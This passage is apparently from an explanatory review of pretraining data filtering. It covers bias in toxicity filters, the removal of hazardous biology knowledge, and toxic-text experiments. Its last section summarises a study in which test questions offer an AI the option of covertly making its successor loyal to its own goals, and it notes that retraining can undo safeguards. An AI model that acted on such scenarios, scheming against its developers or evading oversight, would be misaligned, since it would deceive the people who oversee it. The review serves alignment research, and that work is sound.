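Replacing a word list with a toxicity classifier doesn't necessarily remove this bias. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) reviews earlier studies in which classifiers trained on common hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English offensive. Annotators who knew a tweet's likely dialect were less likely to call it offensive, so part of the bias came from the labels. *How AI Fails* (Ghimire, 2025) found that a widely used classifier scored African American English as 1.8 times as toxic on average as standard American English.

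In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021), Xu, Pathak and colleagues studied what happens to a model when developers rely on such labels. They tested four techniques for reducing toxic output on GPT-2. One trained the model further on comments that annotators had labelled non-toxic. The other three used a classifier or a second model to steer or select GPT-2's output.

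The study measured side effects using perplexity, the exponential of the average prediction penalty per token. If perplexity doubles, the model gives the actual next token half as much probability as before, on average. One steering technique raised perplexity by a factor of 2.1 on harmless tweets in White-aligned English, but by 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned minority identities. Applying another technique more strongly widened the gap between dialects. GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on African American English as on White-aligned English before detoxification, and almost 400 times as high under strong detoxification. Few developers would accept such an extreme setting, but the gap grew with the strength of detoxification for every technique that could affect perplexity.

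Crowdworkers also compared the models' continuations of 100 tweets. The detoxified models wrote worse continuations than the original GPT-2, and the decline was greater for tweets in African American English, where the models often changed the subject.

Xu and colleagues trace the problem to two biases in the labels. Annotators who don't know the dialect misjudge it as toxic, and many truly toxic comments attack minorities, so words such as "gay" and "Muslim" come to predict toxicity. None of the four techniques removes text before pretraining (the closest is further training on non-toxic comments), so this is indirect evidence about pretraining filters. But a pretraining filter that used the same labels would tend to delete the same harmless text.

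### Eight strategies and less disclosure

Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, carried out the first systematic comparison of filters meant to reduce harm. They began by surveying 55 technical reports on English language models and corpora, most of which they found through public rankings of models. They identified eight strategies:

| Strategy | What developers do | Examples |
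|---|---|---|
| Authoritative sources | Use only collections that researchers already trust | BERT |
| Document seeding | Pick pages by a rule of thumb, such as links that Reddit users upvoted | GPT-3 |
| Quality-based | Keep documents that resemble trusted text | GPT-3, Gopher |
| Toxicity classifier | Remove text with a high toxicity score | Qwen, Dolma |
| Rule-based | Remove text that matches a word list or another simple rule | C4, Falcon |
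| URL blacklist | Remove everything from listed sites | Falcon |
| Human-in-the-loop | Have people choose sites or judge examples | Bloom, LaMDA |
| Safety policy | Apply the developer's own policy | Gemini, Llama 3 |

The first two strategies select documents instead of removing them, and the last could cover almost anything. The reports on ten other models or model families, including GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3, mentioned no strategy.

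According to Stranisci and Hardmeier, developers became more open about filtering and then less so. Developers of early models such as BERT paid no attention to harmful content in the corpus. The next generation published their filters and results, which Stranisci and Hardmeier attribute to *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, although Google had built C4 before that paper appeared. More recently, most developers have kept their filtering code and its results private, and attention has moved to post-training. Many still use standard documentation templates but fill them with generic statements. The report on Google's Gemma, for example, mentions "heuristics and model-based classifiers to remove harmful or low-quality content" and gives little further detail. Dolma, the corpus behind the earlier Olmo models, is an exception, as its developers checked their toxicity classifier on several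 dialects of English. Without access to a corpus before and after filtering, outsiders can't repeat the analysis that Dodge and colleagues did of C4.

### Seven filters on the same web pages

For the second part of their study, Stranisci and Hardmeier took five samples of about 103,000 English documents each from the August 2024 Common Crawl. Software found the names of people in the text and matched them to a database of 10.8 million people, built mainly from Wikidata, that recorded their gender and origin. The average sample contained about 128,000 mentions. They then applied seven filters and counted the share of mentions that each one removed. Their term "post-colonial" includes people from formerly colonised countries and minorities such as African Americans.

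| Filter | Western women | Western men | Post-colonial women | Post-colonial men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock word list (used for C4) | 4.2% | 2.3% | 3.0% | 1.6% |
| Hatebase word list | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.9% | 0.6% |
| Perspective API | 0.13% | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| FastText classifier (used for Dolma) | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Profanity-check | 0.89% | 0.21% | 0.52% | 0.22% |
| Similarity to Wikipedia | 12.7% | 15.1% | 11.2% | 17.2% |
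| Similarity to OpenWebText | 33.1% | 44.6% | 33.4% | 42.6% |

Three of the five word lists and toxicity classifiers that Stranisci and Hardmeier tested clearly removed mentions of women at a higher rate than mentions of men. They conclude that this is always the case, but the results for the other two are less clear. For Perspective API, the difference between Western women and Western men was about four mentions per sample, and the Hatebase list removed a slightly larger share of mentions of post-colonial men than of Western women.

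The effect on the whole corpus is also small. Women received about 21.5% of the mentions before filtering and 21.2% after filtering with the Shutterstock list, so the web's own imbalance is far greater than any the filter adds. But the losses fall on particular people. Among Western women, the occupation the filters removed most often was pornographic actor, which isn't one of their five most common occupations in the samples. Part of the gender gap therefore comes from the filters removing the sexual content they were meant to remove, and Stranisci and Hardmeier accept that such removal isn't necessarily bad.

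The filters also removed different things. The five most frequent matches on the Shutterstock list were sexual or anatomical words, one of which, "dick", is also a man's name. The Hatebase list is meant to catch slurs, but its most frequent matches included "slave", "married to" and "of white", which often appear in history and biography. Among the classifiers, profanity-check flagged only 35.8% of the sentences that the FastText classifier flagged. A developer choosing between these tools is also choosing a definition of harm, perhaps without knowing it.

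The last two filters in the table are quality filters, which keep text that resembles Wikipedia or OpenWebText, a collection of pages that Reddit users linked to. They removed far more than the other filters, and removed men at a higher rate than women. They are poor at removing toxic text. The Wikipedia-based filter kept 85% of all sentences but 90.5% of those that the word lists or toxicity classifiers had flagged, according to the study's table (its text gives 93.5%). The OpenWebText-based filter kept 55% of all sentences and 69.3% of the flagged ones. Both filters therefore slightly increased the flagged sentences' share of the corpus. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) reports that quality filters trained on Wikipedia and OpenWebText also tend to favour writing from wealthy, educated and urban areas.

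Stranisci and Hardmeier note that their databases contain more men than women and more Westerners than others, which may distort name matching. They also note that they counted only named individuals, so they missed passages that refer to people by nationality, pronoun or community. They didn't train any models on the filtered text, so they measured what the filters removed but not how removing it would change a model's behaviour.

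A follow-up study, *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026), partly fills the second gap by covering words for gender and origin. Two people also judged 500 sentences for the study, and they would have kept 88.5% of those the filters had flagged. Their most common reason for keeping a sentence was that it gave practical information. One such sentence, flagged by Dolma's classifier, explained how clinicians scrape a wart to examine it. The judges also wanted to keep political opinions and first-person testimony.

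Stranisci and colleagues deliberately chose many sentences on which automated systems disagreed, so the 88.5% is not an estimate of false positives across the web. Both judges were also linguistics students on an internship. In the same study, the Shutterstock list flagged 76.8% of sentences mentioning transgender people, compared with 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender people. These rates are much higher than they would be for ordinary web text, because Stranisci and colleagues counted only sentences that at least one filter had already flagged.

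### Reweighting what remains

A developer who finds that a filter has skewed the corpus can try to correct the balance afterwards. OpenAI did this for DALL-E 2, an image generator released in 2022. The company wanted to remove violent and sexual images from a training set of several hundred million captioned pictures. It set a low threshold for removal because it reasoned that a model can learn something new later more easily than it can forget what it has learned. The filters removed about 5% of the images, and most of those broke no rule.

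OpenAI trained two versions of an earlier image model, one on the filtered data and one on the unfiltered data. Given the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered version drew more men than women, and the filtered version drew almost only men. This may be because filtering had reduced the frequency of the word "woman" in the captions by 14% but that of "man" by only 6%. OpenAI suspected that the original pictures showed women in sexualised contexts more often than men, and that the classifiers might also be biased.

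The remedy was to make some of the remaining images count for more. In OpenAI's illustration, a dataset is half cats and half dogs, and a filter removes half the cats and three quarters of the dogs. Doubling the training penalty for each remaining dog has the same effect as showing every dog twice, and restores the balance. For the real data, OpenAI trained a classifier to guess whether an image came from the unfiltered or the filtered set. If *p* is the probability it gives to "unfiltered", the weight is:

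*p* / (1 − *p*).

An image with *p* = 0.8 therefore counts four times. OpenAI kept this classifier simple because a more powerful one might have learned to reproduce the filter's decisions instead of recognising the broad kinds of image that the filter had made less common. After reweighting, the frequencies of "woman" and "man" were both within 1% of their original values, and the model's output was much closer to the unfiltered model's.

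This is good evidence that developers can repair a shift in proportions they have measured. The same method could help with text. To restore the original ratio between African American and White-aligned English in C4, a developer would count each remaining page in African American English about 1.6 times. But none of those pages contains a listed word, so giving them more weight can't bring back the deleted discussions of sex education or the ways Black speakers use a reclaimed slur among themselves. Giving pages more weight also amounts to repeating them, which makes a model more likely to memorise them.

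### How far better filters help

The other obvious remedy is a more accurate filter. In the example of 10 million documents, 90% of deletions would be correct if the filter still caught 90% of the targets but flagged no more than about one harmless document in 2,000. The filter in the example flags 2% of harmless documents, which is 40 times that rate.

Checking documents in stages reduces the number of wrong deletions. A slower and better model would read only the 244,000 documents that the first filter flagged, or 2.4% of the corpus. If it confirmed 95% of the targets and cleared 90% of the rest, the developer would delete 42,750 targets and 19,900 other documents, and 68% of the deletions would be correct. O'Brien and colleagues estimated that their two-stage filter added less than 1% to the computation needed for training, so the extra computation is a weak reason to rely on a crude word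 list.

Developers can also remove individual tokens instead of whole documents, which would spare most of a long page that contained one offending passage. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) found that this gave a better trade-off and worked even with imperfect labels. Rathi and Radford still call pretraining filtering "a blunt instrument", because their classifier removes text related to a dangerous subject whether or not that text would make the model more dangerous.

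These improvements would greatly reduce the number of false positives, but those that remain are likely to be the hardest cases. A good second-stage model will easily recognise the basketball tournament and the oil prices as harmless. It will have more trouble with a report that quotes a hateful speech at length, and pages of this kind account for most of HarmFormer's false positives. HarmFormer partly learned this mistake from GPT-4o's labels, so using a large model to train or check a smaller one may pass the error on. A developer could therefore delete far fewer harmless pages than Google did with C4 and still lose a disproportionate share of the journalism, history and testimony about the behaviour being filtered.

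## What removing facts and toxic speech does to a model

Developers filter training data to change the model, but counting deleted pages only shows how a filter changes the data. A chatbot that never gives out a recipe for a poison may not have learned it (ignorance), or may have learned it but refuse to share it (restraint). A single request may not reveal which is true, but retraining the model or pasting half the recipe into the conversation will.

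### Telling ignorance from restraint

Restraint requires a model to recognise that a request is harmful and then decline it, whereas a model that lacks the relevant knowledge needs neither ability. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026), a paper on models that write code, cites research suggesting that a model may still recognise a request as harmful while answering it.

Post-training mostly teaches a model to hold back. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research into how models work internally, describes the view that safety training often puts a "wrapper" over abilities the model still has. Safety training may change more than that word suggests. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026), models with full safety training gave far fewer harmful responses than others, even after researchers disabled their ability to refuse.

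A few tests can show which of the two a developer has produced.

| Test | Ignorant model | Restrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Ask directly | Gets it wrong | Refuses |
| Retrain it on unrelated text | Still gets it wrong | May start answering |
| Retrain it on the missing subject | Has to learn it | Recovers quickly |
| Put the facts in the prompt | Uses them | May still refuse |

### Removing facts

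O'Brien and colleagues ran versions of all four tests after removing text related to biological weapons. Their models had 6.9 billion parameters (weights). The exam was WMDP-Bio, which has multiple-choice questions on fairly harmless biology, used as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. The filtered models scored close to chance on it and lost little or no general knowledge.

For comparison, the team took an unfiltered model and applied circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal activity when a forbidden subject comes up. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia articles unrelated to weapons quickly undid the circuit breaking but left the filtered models' scores unchanged. The team then retrained the models on 300 million tokens of relevant scientific papers. The circuit-broken model soon scored as well as the unfiltered one, while the filtered models improved but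 scored lower throughout.

The filtered models did badly only when they had to rely on memory. The team wrote 1,000 new questions based on the abstracts of scientific papers, and when the prompt included the abstract, the filtered models answered nearly as well as the unfiltered one. Circuit breaking protected better than filtering on this test, and combining the two gave the best overall protection. No combination withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the abstract.

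Filtering had therefore left the model without the facts, but anyone who has them can supply them. O'Brien and colleagues point out that this weakness can be useful to a company that keeps its model on its own servers. The company could connect the model to a database of sensitive biology for users it trusts and withhold the database from everyone else.

### What a 33% reduction means

Anthropic found a smaller effect when it removed information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, report that filtering reduced accuracy on questions about such weapons from 33.7% to 30.8%. This drop of 2.9 percentage points is 33% of the model's original margin above chance.

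The questions had four options, so a model that knew nothing would still get 25% right. The team therefore subtracted 25 from both scores before comparing them:

(30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 5.8 / 8.7 ≈ 0.67.

The filtered model lost about a third of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing. Without correcting for guessing, the fall would be about 9%, which understates the effect because a model that only guesses is still expected to score 25%.

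The correction is reasonable, but it makes a small change look large. If a model has learned some of the answers and guesses the rest, a score of 33.7% means it has learned about 12% of them, and a score of 30.8% means about 8%. The unfiltered model had learned few of the answers to begin with. Chen and colleagues also give a margin of 0.4 points on each score. If both scores were off by that much in opposite directions, the reduction could be as small as 25% or as large as 41%.

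The model did not score significantly lower on harmless tests, including ordinary chemistry and biology, so the filter was selective. But the model still had some of the knowledge the filter targeted. It was also only medium-sized, and the team didn't try to retrain it.

They also found that checking documents in stages can fail. The most accurate classifier they tried was a large model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, working from written instructions. It had an F1 of 0.96 on test documents that versions of the same model had generated. When the team added this classifier as a second step, the resulting filter slightly raised the weapons score instead of reducing it. They suspect this happened because real web pages differ too much from the generated ones.

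### Removing tokens instead of documents

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* reports a much larger effect, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Rathi and Radford replaced each medical token with a placeholder. Their largest filtered models, with 1.8 billion parameters, scored about as well as guessing on two medical exams.

The model trained without medical tokens predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computation. For the model trained without whole medical documents, the figure was about one thirtieth. Both methods had a larger effect on larger models, which is encouraging for filtering, although 1.8 billion parameters is still small.

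How long this ignorance lasts depends on how one measures it. *DETER* describes a model with about a billion parameters whose developers had removed the most medical documents, a fifth of the corpus. After further training on about 100,000 tokens of medical papers, roughly the length of a novel, it predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model. When individual tokens were filtered instead of whole documents, catching up took 230,000 tokens. O'Brien and colleagues' models withstood 300 million tokens, more than a thousand times either figure.

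Differences between the tests partly explain the conflicting results. The *DETER* test measures how well a model predicts every word of a medical paper, including its stock phrases and style, which a model can pick up quickly without learning many facts. The exam in O'Brien and colleagues' study is closer to what someone planning harm would need. Even so, *DETER* shows that a model that doesn't know medicine can learn it with very little training, by at least one reasonable measure. *DETER*'s own method, which trains the model against the removed documents, raised the amount of training needed from 100,000 tokens to about 2.1 million.

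O'Brien and colleagues concede that 300 million tokens isn't much in absolute terms, but argue that the right text is hard to get. Making the WMDP datasets and exams cost more than $200,000, and genuinely dangerous material would probably be harder to collect. If that's right, filtering protects best against people who lack expertise, who are also the people a chatbot could help most.

### Refusing questions on a missing subject

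A model that lacks dangerous knowledge may still need to refuse questions about it, since a confident wrong answer about a toxin can also hurt someone. Filtering could plausibly make refusing harder, because the model has to recognise a subject almost absent from its training data.

Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary requests. The model trained on data with medical tokens removed learned this better than the unfiltered model. It refused health questions twice as often, with no notable increase in other refusals. The model trained on data with whole documents removed refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions.

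Their explanation is that the first model only has to distinguish words that were in its training data from words that weren't, so an unfamiliar word such as "catheter" is a signal to refuse. Deleting whole documents leaves scattered medical words in the remaining documents, which may be why the signal was weaker with that method.

A filtered model can learn to refuse to discuss medicine altogether, but it will struggle to refuse one branch of medicine and discuss another. The researchers found that the filtered models' internal activity distinguished text on neurology from text on infectious disease less well than the unfiltered model's did.

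Lee, Han and Yun (2026), in *Mark, Don't Erase*, found the same difficulty. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model to refuse hazardous biology questions, and also trained it on answers to those questions behind a special marker that ordinary users never see. Varying the share of correct answers from 30% to 100% changed how much hazardous knowledge the model kept. Across 24 runs, the models that kept more of it were better at refusing hazardous questions without also refusing harmless ones (rank correlation 0.54). A model that learned only to refuse turned down 97 of 166 general virology questions, compared with 33 for the model that also learned the answers.

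A correlation of 0.54 is moderate, and the method works only if the provider keeps the model on its own servers. But the result means that removing even facts from the training data has a drawback. When harmless and dangerous questions are closely related, as they are in virology, a model trained on the answers can distinguish them more precisely.

### Toxicity filters and the ability to recognise toxicity

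A model's ability to recognize what was removed matters much more when the removed material is toxic speech. *Filtering vs finetuning*, a 2021 blog post on training anti-racist models, made an early case for keeping racist text in the corpus. It argued that a user can always ask for an essay defending a racist claim, and that a model that has seen plenty of essays may write a good one even if its developers removed every racist document. The post therefore recommended letting the model learn what racism is and then training it to argue back. It drew an admittedly imperfect comparison with parents, who should teach a child about racism and how to combat it rather than shelter the child from it.

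For *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) pretrained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each on different selections of text. For one set of models, they started with a version of C4 that had not been filtered with its usual blocklist, and removed documents whose toxicity score from Perspective API was above a threshold that varied between models. They measured how often the models produced toxic text, and how well the models identified it after further training on labelled examples. The changes below are relative to a model trained on the full corpus.

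| What the team removed | Text kept | Identifying toxicity | Producing toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| The least toxic documents | 92% | +1.4% | +15.6% |
| Documents scoring above 0.9 | 95% | −0.9% | −9.0% |
| Documents scoring above 0.5 | 76% | −1.8% | −35.0% |
| Documents scoring above 0.3 | 61% | −5.2% | −52.1% |
| Documents with a word on the C4 blocklist | 79% | −1.8% | −25.6% |

The strictest filter halved the model's toxic output and reduced its average score for recognising toxicity by only about a twentieth, but the loss was uneven. On two of the four test sets, the score dropped by less than two points. It dropped from 84.2 to 75.6 on the set where every model did worst, which was one of two made up of posts designed to fool classifiers. The filtered model could still recognise blatant abuse, but had most trouble with disguised abuse, which is where moderators most need help.

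The strictest filter also removed 39% of the corpus, so part of the damage may come from training on less varied text. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that the smaller corpus may explain why the filtered models did slightly worse on questions unrelated to toxicity. It is harder to explain the top row of the table that way, because removing the least toxic documents also shrank the corpus but gave the best recognition of toxicity on every test set.

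Removing books involves the same trade-off. In a second corpus, the Pile, books contained more profanity, sex and toxicity than the other sources, as well as some of the best writing. Leaving them out reduced a model's toxic output by 6.2% and its recognition of toxicity by 1.3%, so books apparently teach a model both to produce toxic text and to recognise it.

By the standard of the earlier tests, toxicity filtering did not make the model ignorant of toxic speech or train it to hold back. Given toxic prompts, the most heavily filtered model still scored 55.0 for toxic continuations, down from 84.6. It had also become worse at recognising toxic text. Longpre and colleagues concluded that developers should prioritise recognition during pretraining and reduce toxic output later, though they tested only the first step.

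### Why rare concepts are hard to correct

*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model trained on more toxic text is easier to correct in post-training. The study started from a theory about how models store concepts.

While a model reads, its internal activity is a long list of numbers, which can be treated as a position in a space with many dimensions. A concept such as toxicity often corresponds to a direction in that space. A space can't have more directions at right angles to one another than it has dimensions, and models have far more concepts than dimensions, so some directions must overlap. If the direction for toxicity overlaps with the direction for medical vocabulary, pushing the model away from toxicity also pushes it away from medical vocabulary.

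Li and colleagues call this overlap entanglement. If *v*ᵢ is an arrow of length one pointing in the direction of concept *i*, the entanglement of that concept is:

*E*ᵢ = max over all *j* ≠ *i* of |*v*ᵢ · *v*ⱼ|.

The product *v*ᵢ · *v*ⱼ is the cosine of the angle between two arrows. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The formula uses the absolute value because opposite arrows are as hard to adjust separately as arrows that point the same way. A concept's entanglement is therefore its largest overlap with any other concept.

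Some entanglement is unavoidable. Three lines on a flat sheet of paper can be at most 60 degrees apart, and the cosine of 60 degrees is 0.5, so at least one pair must overlap by 0.5 or more. For *N* concepts in *M* dimensions, a result known as the Welch bound says that the largest entanglement is at least:

√((*N* − *M*) / ((*N* − 1)*M*)).

With 12 concepts in four dimensions, this is √(8/44), or about 0.43.

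The team built a toy model of that size. Its training text came from three artificial sources, each with four distinctive sequences of symbols, so the model had 12 features to store in four dimensions. They made one source rarer than the other two, by varying amounts, and trained the model ten times on each mixture. Features of the common sources had an entanglement of about 0.8, nearly twice the theoretical minimum. Features of the rare source were more entangled, and their entanglement fell towards 0.8 as the source became more common.

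If toxicity behaves like the rare source in the toy model, then filtering out toxic text makes toxicity harder to adjust without side effects. Extending a result from a four-dimensional toy model to toxicity is a large step, so the team then trained real language models.

### Adding 4chan to the corpus

They used Olmo-1B, an early Olmo model with about a billion parameters. They trained every version on the same amount of text from C4 and varied how much they added from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for extreme abuse. The 4chan posts made up 0%, 5%, 10%, 15%, 20% or 25% of the corpus, which ranged from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens in total. They trained each version twice. Keeping the amount of C4 text constant meant that no model could do worse simply because it was trained on less ordinary writing.

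General ability barely changed. On MMLU, a standard exam covering 57 subjects, models trained on the same total number of tokens scored 31.2% with no 4chan text and 32.8% when 4chan text made up a fifth of the corpus.

Adding 4chan text to the training data improved the model's recognition of toxic text. The team trained simple classifiers, called probes, to judge whether a passage was toxic from the activity of individual parts of the model. The probes were about one percentage point more accurate on average in the model trained on 25% 4chan text than in the model trained on none. More parts of that model also gave very accurate readings, which mattered more for what followed. Of the 50 tokens closest to each model's toxicity direction, about 11 were toxic words in the model trained with 4chan text, compared with about 6 in the other.

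In the main experiment, each model continued 3,000 prompts from ToxiGen, a dataset of statements about minority groups, and Perspective API scored the continuations for toxicity from 0 to 100. The table compares models trained on data with no 4chan text and with 10%, before and after various corrections. Loss is the average prediction error on ordinary web text, so a higher figure means a less capable model.

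| Correction | Toxicity, no 4chan | Toxicity, 10% 4chan | Loss, no 4chan | Loss, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 41.4 | 49.5 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Prompt asking for respect | 32.1 | 29.1 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
| Preference training | 38.9 | 27.5 | 2.71 | 2.73 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 8.2 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
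| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 2.88 | 3.23 |

Before any further training, the model trained on 4chan text was more toxic than the one trained without it, as expected. Preference training, which shows a model pairs of answers and rewards it for favouring the better one, made the 4chan model the less toxic of the two. It cut that model's toxicity score from 49.5 to 27.5 but barely changed the other's. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains on good answers alone, left the two models less than two points apart. One possible reason is that comparing a better answer with a worse one helps most if the model can already distinguish them.

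Steering had the largest effect. It leaves the weights unchanged and shifts the model's internal activity away from the toxicity direction as the model writes. The strong setting cut the score to 2.6 but raised the loss from 2.62 to 3.23, which multiplies perplexity by about 1.8, an increase few developers would accept. The weak setting is better evidence because it cut the score to 16.3 with almost no rise in loss. Even strong steering couldn't bring the model trained without 4chan text down to 16.3, and it did more damage to that model.

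With steering, toxicity fell as the share of 4chan text in the training data rose to 10%, then increased at higher shares. After preference training, toxicity was lowest at 15%.

### Limits of the 4chan experiment

Li and colleagues are too sure of their results when they call them a "definitive answer" to whether to filter toxic text. Their models had a billion parameters and were trained on about 20 billion tokens, whereas the larger Olmo 3 model was pretrained on nearly 6 trillion. Even after filtering, that much text may contain enough abuse for a model to form a clear concept of it.

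All the toxic text came from 4chan, whose posts have their own slang and format. The models may have learned to recognise 4chan and avoid sounding like it, which is easier than avoiding abuse in general. On the open web, hostile passages are scattered through otherwise ordinary pages.

The comparison also differs from the choice that developers usually face. Li and colleagues treat C4 as clean, but by Mendu and colleagues' labels its share of toxic pages is still about half that of raw Common Crawl. The experiment therefore compared a little toxic text with a great deal of it. It shows that adding concentrated abuse can help, but it did not test whether an unfiltered crawl would do better than a filtered one. With 5% 4chan text, preference training still gave a lower score than with none (33.9 against 38.9), so smaller amounts may help too.

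Only Perspective API scored the output for toxicity. It tends to react to offensive words, so a model that expressed the same contempt politely could get a low score. One other test didn't use Perspective API. It attacked the models with automatically generated prompts meant to draw out harmful answers. Without steering, the attack worked about 80% of the time on both models. With strong steering, it worked 46% of the time on the model trained without 4chan text and 38.5% of the time on the model trained with it. That is a difference of 15 successful attacks out of 200, and steering this strong makes a model much worse at other tasks.

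### Why removal suits facts better than conduct

The experiments on weapons and medicine favour removal, while those on toxic speech favour keeping at least some of the text. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that this is because facts are precise and come from a small share of documents. A model that hasn't read how to do a particular laboratory procedure can't easily work it out from the remaining text. Being insulting or going along with a harmful request takes no precise knowledge, and a model can learn either from the examples in nearly any large body of human writing.

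They present this as speculation, but they tested part of it on a model that another team had pretrained on text filtered for harmful content in general. The model wasn't consistently harder to retrain for harmful purposes than unfiltered models, and a prompt with enough bad examples could bring out harmful behaviour.

The vocabulary differs too. Medical terms can be almost absent from a filtered corpus, so their appearance in a question is itself a warning. But most insults consist of ordinary words. "People like you should go back where you came from" uses only words that also appear in travel writing, and only someone familiar with how people use the sentence will recognise it as abuse.

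Prompts also undermine the filtering of conduct more than the filtering of facts. The filtered biology models could answer questions once someone pasted in the relevant abstract, but an attacker had to find the abstract first. A request for abusive speech usually supplies everything the model lacks. If someone pastes in a page from a 1920s racist pamphlet and asks for a version in the style of a policy brief, a model that has never read such a pamphlet can still write it, because it has learned the style from other documents. Filtering out such pamphlets may also leave the model with no reason to hesitate.

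*Filtering vs finetuning* predicted that filtering would work less well as models got better at generalising. For facts, the opposite has happened so far. Rathi and Radford's filter had more effect on larger models. The prediction is more plausible for conduct, because better generalisation lets a model produce a kind of text it has never seen.

Deleting abuse from the training data is therefore a poor substitute for teaching a model to decline to produce it. Pretraining text can still have a lasting effect on conduct, and *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found that the effects of training on text about how AI systems behave persisted through post-training. Removal works best for facts that a model couldn't reconstruct and that few harmless users need, which is a much smaller category than harmful text. It includes the poison recipe, but not the pamphlet or much of virology.

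## Removing bad examples compared with adding good ones

Deleting abuse from a corpus gives a model less of it to imitate, but doesn't show the model how to behave instead. A chatbot that is insulted or told to hide a mistake still has to respond, and its response depends on what its training text suggests a chatbot would do. Some developers therefore add text that shows or describes good behaviour. This works only if a model picks up dispositions from accounts of how others behave. If it does, a developer can delete bad accounts, add good ones, or do both.

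### Eighty written answers

*Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets*, a 2021 OpenAI paper by Solaiman and Dennison, gave an early demonstration that adding text works. They chose eight sensitive subjects, such as violence, health and political opinion, and wrote down the position they wanted GPT-3 to take on each. They wrote 80 questions and hired a professional writer to answer them in 40 to 340 words each. Ten questions, such as "What makes a person beautiful?", targeted subjects on which GPT-3 did badly, and the other 70 covered general subjects such as history and technology. The dataset took up about 120 kilobytes, roughly one part in five million of GPT-3's training data.

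Solaiman and Dennison fine-tuned versions of GPT-3 with 125 million to 175 billion parameters on these 80 answers. To check whether any well-written text would have the same effect, they fine-tuned other copies on 100 snippets from books and Wikipedia. Raters who didn't know which model had produced an answer scored how well it matched the chosen positions. The models trained on the 80 answers scored best. Their output also had the lowest average toxicity, as measured by Perspective API, followed by the copies trained on snippets and then the original models. The largest models improved the most, and on most tests of ability the largest one scored within 1% of the original.

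Retraining on the 80 answers changed GPT-3's tone more reliably than its stereotypes. When prompted to describe Jewish people, the original models favoured a derogatory word and "Holocaust", while the retrained ones favoured "intelligence". For Muslims, the largest retrained model's top word was "heterosexual". The experiment showed that adding good examples in post-training can take little data, but it did not compare this with deleting bad ones from the corpus.

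### Stories about AI systems

*Alignment Pretraining* directly compares removing bad examples with adding good ones, using text about AI. The web has many films, novels and essays in which AI systems deceive or kill people, and a model that has learned it is an AI system may treat them as a guide to its own behaviour. *Alignment Pretraining* calls this self-fulfilling misalignment. A misaligned model acts against its developers' intentions.

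The team compared models with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on 500 billion tokens of web text and 50 billion tokens of midtraining data. One model's data was unfiltered. For another, a blocklist removed every document that contained a term such as "HAL 9000", "OpenAI" or "LLM", or that combined a word such as "robot" with one such as "dangerous". The blocklist flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data. The team accepted that it would remove many documents by mistake, because they wanted it to miss as few as possible. For example, it removed a news report on a public meeting about military ethics, and a podcast transcript that was mostly an advertisement for a networking course. The team repeated remaining documents to replace the removed text.

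Two further models were trained on the unfiltered corpus plus synthetic documents, such as news articles, textbook chapters and plot summaries, which made up about 1% of their training tokens. One model's documents described AI systems behaving badly in high-stakes situations, while the other's described AI systems behaving well, often after considering the bad option.

Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the test's 4,174 two-choice questions from texts on AI safety. In one question, the model is in charge of designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' stated goals or, secretly, to the model's own. The synthetic documents covered the situations in 2,671 questions but not in the other 1,503, which show whether the effect carries over to new situations.

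The table gives the share of misaligned choices. Every model had the same post-training, and the figures for after post-training come from tests in which the model was also instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless.

| Training text about AI | Covered questions, base model | Covered, after post-training | Other questions, base model | Other, after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 44.7% | 33.5% | 39.6% | 31.3% |
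| Filtered | 30.9% | 27.7% | 21.7% | 23.1% |
| Bad examples added throughout | 50.8% | 20.9% | 40.1% | 14.5% |
| Good examples added throughout | 9.2% | 9.3% | 5.9% | 7.1% |
| Filtered, with good examples added throughout | 4.2% | 7.3% | 4.0% | 5.9% |
| Bad examples added in midtraining only | 67.2% | 42.3% | 59.8% | 38.0% |
| Good examples added in midtraining only | 6.0% | 13.8% | 4.3% | 13.3% |

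Filtering cut the base model's misaligned choices from 45% to 31% on the covered questions and from 40% to 22% on the others. Adding good examples cut them to 9% and 6%. Adding bad examples throughout training raised them to 51% on the covered questions and left them at 40% on the others.

Removing bad examples and adding good ones together gave lower scores than adding good examples alone, but post-training removed most of the difference. In tests without the instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained with both methods did slightly worse on the covered questions (15.6% against 13.2%). The team concluded that filtering such a large corpus wasn't worth the trouble or the loss of useful text.

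The researchers think filtering had a weaker effect because the filtered model had read almost nothing about AI systems in high-stakes situations, and so had little basis for choosing well. A personality test offers some support for this. The filtered base model's answers were closer to random than the unfiltered model's, and the filtered model scored higher on traits such as psychopathy.

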